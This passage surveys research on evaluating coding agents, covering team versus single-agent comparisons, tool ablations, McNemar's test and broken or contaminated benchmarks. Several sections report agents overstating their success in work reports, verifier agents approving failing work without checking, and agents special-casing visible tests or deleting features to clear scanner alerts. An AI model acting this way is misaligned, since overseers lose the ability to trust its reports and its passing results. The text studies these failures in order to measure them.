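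The Translator and the Validator repeat their steps until everything passes or they reach five rounds. Every agent can query the code directly, so none has to rely on another agent's description of it. The Translator gets the test results through the Validator's report, but it can also run commands itself.

The separate Validator has a similar purpose to ExecCritic's separation of testing from repair. The separation is only partial here because the Translator translates both the code and the tests, and could make the same mistake in each.

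On 118 real projects with about 230,000 lines of code, ReCodeAgent's translations passed 86.5% of 2,107 tests the agents had not seen. Four earlier systems, each run on its own part of the benchmark, passed 25.7% in total. ReCodeAgent averaged 57 minutes and $15.30 per project.

The ablations removed one agent at a time, or gave the whole job to a single agent:

| Configuration | Change in share of tests passed (points) |
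|---|---|
| Without the Analyzer | −22.7 |
| Without the Planning agent | −25.3 |
| Without the Validator | −30.3 |
| One agent with a condensed prompt | −61.2 |
| One agent with all the prompts joined together | −62.4 |

These are some of the largest benefits of a team in any recent coding experiment. Translating a project suits a team because the task is long, and later agents can work from a plan or a table of names without the full history of how an earlier agent produced it. A single agent has to keep the analysis, plan, translation and test output in one context.

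The extra agents themselves probably contribute less than the table suggests. The experiment did not hold compute equal across configurations, and it ran each one only once. Removing the Validator also removed the loop of testing and repair, so the 30.3-point loss reflects the lack of test feedback as well as the lack of a second agent. A single agent that wrote the same plan to a file and cleared its context before each phase would be a stronger baseline than one with a very long prompt.

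No ablation removed a tool, so the results don't show whether sharing the language server helped. The agents rarely used it. They called the ordinary tools for reading files, running commands and editing about 15,000 times each, and the tool that shows a file's structure about 1,000 times. They asked the language server for documentation about 150 times and for a definition about 40 times.

### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

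Comparing a team of agents with a single agent is more useful when the single agent may make as many model calls as the team. A team that makes twenty calls ought to do better than an agent that makes one.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten one ordinary answer from a single model and could also be compared with several independent answers combined, for instance by majority vote. The team's advantage disappeared in 53 of them. Across all comparisons with a combined-answer baseline or a budget-matched one, teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower.

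In one of the clearest cases, agents lost part of the benefit of having five answers by discussing them. Across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time. A majority vote over five agents' initial answers reached 74.7%, but the agents reached only 71.5% after two rounds of debate.

PACE includes a formula for the number of independent answers that cost as many tokens as a debate. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers, the number is

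k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 10 + 10 = 20. The vote over five answers therefore won with far fewer tokens. Patches rarely match closely enough for a vote, so a fair baseline for a coding team would be several independent patches and one further call that reads them all and chooses.

Tran and Kiela reached a similar result on multi-step reasoning questions. With equal budgets of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat teams across three model families. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) found that single agents did about as well at code review as teams of specialised reviewers, and sometimes better.

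In apparent contrast, *AgentForge* (2026) resolved 40.0% of SWE-bench Lite with a team of agents, 28 points more than a ReAct baseline. Part of that gap probably comes from a weak single-agent baseline, which resolved only 12%, while SWE-agent had reached 18.0% with GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. The ablations, run on 100 tasks, are more informative. Removing any agent lowered the score, and the Tester and Debugger together contributed most. Those two roles provide test results and repair, which a single agent can also have.

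### Does the number of tools matter?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison that includes coding agents. It tested up to nine models on six benchmarks with 2 to 16 tools. Every system had the same tools and prompts, and a single agent could take as many steps in total as a team.

The table compares a single agent with two types of team. In an independent team, the agents don't communicate, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work, checks the results and combines them. The figures are average success rates in per cent, some calculated from relative changes.

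| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 3 | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| PlanCraft (planning in a game) | 4 | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 5 | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 16 | 63 | 56 | 62 |

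Teams helped greatly with financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. They did badly in PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before. On SWE-bench, no type of team beat the single agent, which scored 52.2%. The closest was a hybrid team, in which agents also talked to one another, with 51.1%. Each model attempted only 20 of the SWE-bench tasks, too few to show whether a good team is slightly better or worse than one agent.

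According to the paper's summary, coordination between agents hurts most on tasks with many tools. The evidence is thin, because nobody varied the number of tools on the same task and the six benchmarks differ in many other ways. On the task with the most tools, a team of agents that debated as equals scored 66.4%, better than the single agent, and the paper recommends such a team for tasks with 16 tools. The claim rests mainly on a regression where the interaction between efficiency and the number of tools has a coefficient of −0.096. The negative sign means that efficiency is less strongly associated with success as tools are added, which is almost the opposite of the claim. The interaction is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks.

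Kim and colleagues also propose that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold fits the results on SWE-bench and financial analysis, but it has the same statistical weakness. If it is roughly right, teams would probably not help with coding, because the best single agents passed 45% on SWE-bench Verified long ago.

PACE offers a plausible reason for a threshold of some kind. It derives a condition for rounds of discussion with the same form as Hegde's condition for revisions. If a round corrects a wrong agent with probability 0.3 and misleads a correct one with probability 0.1, discussion does harm once more than 75% of the agents are correct.

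TeamBench shows this pattern within one benchmark. On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the full team scored only 0.5 points more than a single agent, which could be chance. On the 20% of tasks where the single agent did worst, the team scored 15.7 points more. On the 60% where the single agent did best, the team scored between 6.8 and 10.1 points less. As in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, some of this is an artefact, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the same runs they used for the comparison.

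Unlike debate, tools can also give a team information from outside. PACE proves that if all the agents have the same information, their messages can't add any, but the proof excludes outside feedback such as a test result. An agent that has run a test knows something the others don't, so the result can be worth sending. By this reasoning, a second agent can add evidence by running a different test, but with the same files and no new check it mostly adds another sample. For the team to benefit, the evidence still has to reach the agent that edits the code.

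No experiment seems to have compared the three arrangements directly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends holding the tools and access rules constant when comparing teams, so that differences come from coordination. That makes sense for studying coordination, but it can't show which agent should have the test runner.

### Duplicate checks

Agents that share all the tools can easily repeat one another's work. In one PlanCraft task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the crafting to another and an inventory check to a third, although all of them could already see the inventory. Across the six benchmarks, centralised teams took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents.

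Repeating a linter run wastes little time, but if three agents each run a 24-minute test suite on the same code, the two redundant runs waste 48 minutes of machine time. A harness could prevent most of this waste by storing each result with the version of the code that was checked, and running the tool again only after a relevant change.

Agents may also repeat a failure that another agent has already had. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) describes two agents that worked in parallel on the same travel plan, where one agent recorded its failure only in its private notes. The researchers built one remedy that let agents look up what others had done and another in which the framework stepped in automatically. Neither had a detectable effect on a customer-service benchmark. Equivalent configurations differed by −3 to +18 points, so an experiment of that size could easily have missed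 a real benefit, and it could also have shown a large benefit that did not exist.

### Verification that nobody owns

Dividing the tools by role can leave no agent able to verify the whole result. In TeamBench, the Executor can run tests but doesn't know all the requirements, while the Verifier knows the requirements but can't run anything. RA-Gen has a similar gap, because the agent with the scanners works before the code exists. Independent teams have no verifier, which may be why they did worst on four of the six benchmarks in the table.

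Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures are estimates of extra work based on the text of the agents' runs, not counts of failed tasks. The increase in failed tasks was much smaller. On SWE-bench, independent teams failed 55.6% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 47.8% that single agents failed.

A central agent doesn't guarantee good verification either, particularly if it never sees what its helpers see. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) examined 104 failed runs of three older frameworks with GPT-4o models. Some planners assigned steps that the other agents couldn't carry out, and some repeated a failed step without learning from it.

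### Reviewers that accept a false report

A reviewer often has only the working agent's account of what it did, and that account can be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) analyses 339 claims that agents admitted were false or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent reported that it had fixed a database's setup, but its code discarded every command that was supposed to create the tables. These are only cases that users noticed, so they don't show how often agents make false reports.

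An agent's unverified claim can spread when another agent reads it. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), a very small study, rechecked ten announcements of a fix in a working multi-agent system and reports that 40% of the claims about code could not be verified. An agent that reads such an announcement may skip its own precautions because it believes a protection is already active.

TeamBench's Verifiers were poor at catching false claims. They approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the benchmark's tests, and wrongly rejected fewer than 19% of those that passed. The wrong-approval rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Many runs ended without a verdict, and counting those as rejections lowers the overall wrong-approval rate to 22.3%. With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the Verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

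The researchers read 384 of the wrong approvals. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often approved the work without opening the Executor's logs. Gemini 3 Flash tended to repeat the Executor's claim that the task was complete without comparing it with the requirements. Sometimes a Verifier tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it.

Cuadron and Gupta found that models reviewing a finished implementation barely did better than chance, even though an outside test result helped agents repair their code. This is evidence against reviewers that can only read, not against reviewers in general. They recommend sending the verifier's findings directly to the subagents, not just to the agent that delegated the work. A harness can do this by running the final check itself and attaching the command, exit code and failing lines to the handover. The receiving agent can still misread them, but it no longer has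 to rely on another agent's claim that the tests passed.

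## How can one tell whether a tool helped?

An agent can run every available check and still submit a wrong patch, or fix a bug without running any. An evaluation therefore needs separate measures of the final code, the agent's steps, and whether each tool call was warranted.

| What to measure | Suitable metrics | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The final code | Resolve rate, share of target tests that now pass, old tests that now fail, success of real attacks | Only as good as the oracle |
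| The agent's work | Calls, tokens, time and cost per task, share of alerts that led to an edit, whether a check ran after the last edit | A busy agent isn't necessarily a successful one |
| Each call | Change in the chance of success due to the call, share of useful calls that the agent missed | Needs runs from the same point with and without the call |

The amount of work an agent does is a poor indicator of its result. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), the median number of steps per run ranged from 33 to 166 across seven models and had little relation to their scores.

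Judging a single call takes the most computation. Wu and colleagues measured need and utility by having a model answer each question with and without a tool, but a coding agent calls tools in the middle of a long task. A harness could save the project and the context just before a call, then let the agent continue several times with the tool and several times without it. If the agent solved the task in seven of ten runs with the tool and five of ten without, the estimated utility would be 0.2, although chance could easily produce a difference that large in so few runs.

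### Which tool calls go with success

Studying existing trajectories takes much less compute because it requires no new runs. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) did this in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* for six models that had attempted SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent. A small language model sorted their tool calls into reading, analysing, searching, editing, testing and other. Analysing here means working out how code behaves or what depends on what, for example with a script that lists which functions call one another. The researchers count reading and analysing together as understanding.

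They then correlated each measure with success, on a scale from −1 to 1. These were the eight strongest:

| Measure | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Reading and analysis calls | −0.200 |
| Tokens spent on all tool calls | −0.178 |
| Tokens spent on editing | −0.177 |
| Reading calls | −0.171 |
| Lines edited | −0.159 |
| Analysis calls | −0.158 |
| All tool calls | −0.157 |
| Editing calls | −0.151 |

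Every correlation is negative, so agents that did more of any listed activity tended to fail more often. Reading and analysis calls predicted failure slightly better than the number of edited lines, a common measure of difficulty. The list includes no measure of testing. All the correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for only about 4% of the variation in success.

A negative correlation between reading code and success doesn't show that reading causes failure. Hard tasks require more reading and are easier to fail, which would produce a negative correlation even if every call helped. Agents read, analysed, tested and edited more on tasks that human engineers had rated as longer. An agent may also keep reading because it is already stuck. Balepur and colleagues checked that differences between the models didn't explain the result, but that check doesn't account for differences between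 the tasks. The result is therefore not a reason for an agent to stop opening files, and a negative correlation for test runs would not be a reason to stop testing.

The researchers therefore built a task where they could control how much code an agent has to understand. The agent receives two classes that do almost the same thing and must move their shared logic into a parent class, leaving only the differences in the original two. Renamed variables and rearranged formulas disguise what the classes share. As the classes grew from 5 to 200 lines, accuracy fell, and calls for reading and analysis increased far more than calls for editing.

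This is better evidence, because the researchers varied the amount of code themselves. It shows that agents struggle with at least one kind of task that requires a lot of understanding. The failures were fairly mild, though, since the program still behaved correctly in over 90% of cases. Agents failed mostly by leaving shared lines in the separate classes. The experiment also didn't vary the tools, so it can't show what a reading or analysis tool contributes.

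The study also compares models with and without tools. On the largest versions of most tasks, GPT-5.4 Mini with tools did better than the stronger GPT-5.5 without them. Tools probably explain much of this, since agents could write scripts to search and edit long programs. But the agents also worked over many turns in GitHub Copilot's harness, while the models without tools had to rewrite the whole program in one answer.

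### Changing only the tool

A sound ablation keeps the tasks, model, harness, prompt and limits the same and varies only access to the tool. Comparing two published agents, one with a linter and one without, falls well short of this standard. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, depending on which of nine harnesses it ran in. A linter's effect would be hard to detect among differences that large.

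*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) is a good example of a controlled comparison, although it tests a set of harness features rather than a linter or test runner. Both conditions used the same model, tasks, context window, time limit and evaluator, and differed in one configuration package. The package shortened old tool results, interrupted repeated or stalled work, and prevented a few predictable command errors. With a small context window, it raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

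The package clearly helped in this setup, but the experiment can't show which of its three parts was responsible without a further run for each. The result also depended on the context window. With 262,144 tokens instead of 20,480, the two conditions had similar scores on SWE-bench Verified. The measured effect of a tool with long output could depend on the window in the same way, so its ablation should use the window that the agent will have in practice.

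Lewis also recorded the share of each task's target tests that a patch passed. On FeatureBench, a harder benchmark, the number of complete solutions rose only from two to three out of 183, but the average share of target tests passed rose from 10.5% to 19.6%. A partial score can show progress that the resolve rate misses, but it can also give credit to a patch that nobody would accept, so it is best to report both.

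Telling an agent not to use a tool measures the effect of the instruction, which the agent may ignore, rather than the effect of removing the tool. Claude Code, for example, still tried to run tests after a prompt had banned them. If half of the runs in the "without" condition use the tool anyway, the measured difference will usually understate the tool's effect.

Removing a tool also takes some care. Taking `run_tests` off the tool list achieves little if the agent can still run pytest from a shell. Deleting pytest from the environment may lead the agent to waste ten steps trying to install it, which then affects the comparison. It is cleaner to remove the tool from the schemas and the prompt, block other routes to it, and briefly tell the agent that it is unavailable. That notice also makes the conditions slightly different, but probably less so than ten wasted steps would.

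The evaluation should also report how often the agent used the tool when it had access. If Claude never calls an optional type checker, an unchanged resolve rate shows that offering it made no difference, but the alerts might still have helped if Claude had seen them.

When a tool's feedback leads to extra attempts, the control should get the same number of attempts without the feedback.

### McNemar's test

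Even a well-designed ablation can give a misleading answer by chance. Both conditions use the same tasks, so the results come in pairs. The agent can solve a task in both conditions, in neither, only with the tool, or only without it. Tasks with the same outcome in both conditions don't help decide which condition is better.

McNemar's test uses only the tasks where the outcomes differ. Let x be the number that the agent solved only with the tool, and y the number that it solved only without. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which compares code before and after a review, calls these fixes and regressions. If the tool makes no difference, each task of this kind is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test asks how often n = x + y tosses would split at least as unevenly as x and y did. When x and y differ, the exact probability is

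p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

where m is the smaller of x and y, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of n. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if p is below 0.05.

In the TestPrune experiment, SWE-agent solved 16 more tasks overall with the selected tests but lost 8 that it had solved before, so it must have gained 24. A split of 24 to 8 would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.007). With 58 gains and 42 losses, the net gain would still be 16 tasks, but p would be 0.13. Evaluators should therefore report the gains and losses as well as the total solved with and without the tool.

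The exact test is rather conservative with small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a variant called mid-p, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the p-value. For TestPrune, this lowers p from 0.007 to 0.005. In one of their medical examples, with 21 patients, it lowers p from 0.070 to 0.039, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. Researchers should choose which version to use before they see the results.

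McNemar's test also assumes that the tasks are independent. Tasks from one project often share code and tests, so a tool that suits Django may help on many Django tasks for the same reason, yet the test counts each gain as separate evidence. When Lewis grouped the results by project and corrected for testing several outcomes, the increase in solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified was no longer statistically significant.

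### How many tasks an ablation needs

Before running an ablation, a researcher can calculate how many tasks it needs. Let d be the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction, and δ the net gap between the conditions. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula that Connor published in 1987:

N = [z₁√d + z₂√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ, z₂ is 0.84.

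Suppose 15% of tasks change outcome, with 9% gained and 6% lost. The net gap is three percentage points, so d = 0.15 and δ = 0.03:

N = [1.96 × √0.15 + 0.84 × √0.1491]² / 0.0009 ≈ 1,300

An ablation on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would detect this effect only about 41% of the time. A typical result would be 45 gains and 30 losses, which gives p = 0.11.

The 15% assumption is realistic, though slightly high. When Lewis ran GPT-5.5 in two ordinary harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, the outcomes differed on 12.4% of the tasks. The next table shows how the required number of tasks depends on both quantities.

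| Net gap | 10% of tasks change | 15% of tasks change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,850 | 11,770 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 2,940 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,310 |
| 5 points | 310 | 470 |

If removing a tool changes the outcome on 15% of 100 tasks, an ablation can reliably detect only a gap in resolve rate of about 11 points or more. Detecting a gap half that size takes roughly four times as many tasks. Most measured effects of linters, type checkers and language servers on the resolve rate are smaller than five points, so a non-significant result on a few hundred tasks is weak evidence that a tool does nothing.

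Pairing, which means running the same tasks with and without the tool, reduces the number of tasks needed. With a different set of tasks in each condition, a researcher would need about 3,600 tasks per condition to detect a rise in success rate from 70% to 73%. Across 40 comparisons of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many items as an unpaired one.

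Ignoring the fact that two runs used the same tasks can hide a real effect. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model solved 439 of 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks before extra training and 474 after it. An analysis that treated the two runs as independent samples gave p = 0.059. If 15% of the tasks changed outcome, McNemar's test, which pairs the results by task, would give p ≈ 0.001.

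Repeating each task several times also helps, because some outcomes vary randomly between runs. The researcher can then average the runs for each task and compare the averages. Counting five runs of 100 tasks as 500 separate tasks would be a mistake, because runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes.

### When the guide is also the judge

An evaluation is circular if the analyser that guided the agent's revisions also scores the result, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. Suppose 100 programs each contain one security flaw, and a scanner flags 20 of them. An agent revises those 20 until the scanner raises no alerts. By the scanner's count, the number of insecure programs has fallen from 20 to zero, but the 80 it never flagged are still insecure. Some of the 20 may be too, because an agent can clear an alert by rewriting the code in a form that the rule doesn't match. It can also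 clear an alert by deleting the feature.

The loop stops when no alerts are left, so the final count is almost guaranteed to be low. Lunghi and colleagues avoided this problem by using a separate oracle, which confirmed few of the gains the scanners showed. Using a second scanner only partly solves the problem, since scanners often look for the same patterns and miss the same flaws. Running real attacks is better, as long as the evaluation also checks that the program still works.

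The compile rate alone can overstate how much a tool helped. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) describes a system that checks translated code while a model is writing it. Without the feedback from these checks, the share of programs that compiled fell by 11 percentage points (p = 0.035), but the share that worked correctly fell by only two (p = 0.754). The experiment used 100 programs, so it could easily have missed a real effect on correctness.

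Visible tests create the same problem. If an agent can run the tests that decide its score, it can revise its patch or special-case the tests until they pass, and the final pass rate no longer shows how the code behaves on other inputs. Such an experiment can still estimate how much nearly perfect feedback would help, as Meta's did. To measure whether the code is right, the evaluation needs tests that the agent never ran and that played no part in choosing the patch. If a harness generates ten patches and submits the one that passes the most visible tests, those tests are no longer independent evidence that the patch is correct.

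Counting alerts is fine when the developer cares about the alerts themselves. For example, a team that forbids unused imports can fairly score an agent by how many it leaves in the code.

### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

No public benchmark currently combines sound tests, fresh tasks and a large enough sample. SWE-bench Verified has problems with all three. OpenAI audited 138 of its tasks and found two main faults. In 35.5% of them, the tests were too narrow and required details that the issue didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features beyond those in the issue. For example, one task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The faulty tasks found in the audit make up about a sixth of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the unaudited tasks.

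To test for contamination (training on the tasks or their solutions), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task. Given little more than a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact fix to a username rule in Django. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

SWE-bench Verified can't rank the leading agents on its public leaderboard. As of July 2026, the top two entries had each solved 396 tasks. All of the top ten had solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so their results differed on only 164. Liu and colleagues applied McNemar's test to the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty and found no significant differences. Dropping the tasks on which all the agents agree spreads the scores out but adds no evidence, because McNemar's test already ignores those tasks. The benchmark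 would need about 26,000 tasks of the same kind to separate a typical pair near the top. These entries date from 2025 or earlier, so the analysis doesn't cover the newest models.

SWE-bench Pro was meant to solve some of these problems. According to its maker, Scale Labs, it has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public and 276 come from private code. The public tasks use code under strict open-source licences such as the GPL, which Scale Labs expected to deter companies from training on that code. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

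OpenAI's audit of the public tasks combined reviews by AI agents with reviews by five engineers per task. The agents found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asks for one space where the hidden test expects two. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

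These faults affect both sides of an ablation, but they don't cancel out, and all three tend to make a useful tool look less useful than it is. If a test rejects every correct patch, or if the model has memorized the repair, the tool cannot change the outcome. A test that accepts incomplete repairs hides the benefit of a tool that would have exposed them.

Newer benchmarks have better safeguards but fewer tasks. ExpertCrowd-SWE has 100 tasks, 76 of them private, written by working engineers and covering 87 projects and 11 languages. Before release, Pigott checked that the reference solution earned full marks and that unchanged code earned none. Nearly half of the tasks also come with alternative, lazy or deceptive patches that the grader has to classify correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant even with five runs per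 task. The training experiment that also used SWE-bench Pro included only 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 and 20 from SWE-Marathon, two other recent benchmarks.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with the results of task audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The same record would be useful for an ablation, since a tool's effect is more convincing if it also appears on the cleaner subset.

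A company can also build a benchmark from its own private repositories, which models are much less likely to have seen. Liu and colleagues recommend testing the model in the harness the company will actually use and stating in advance the smallest difference the benchmark can detect. They also advise deciding beforehand how to score runs that time out. This matters especially for slow tools, because a test suite can use up the time limit before the agent submits a correct patch.
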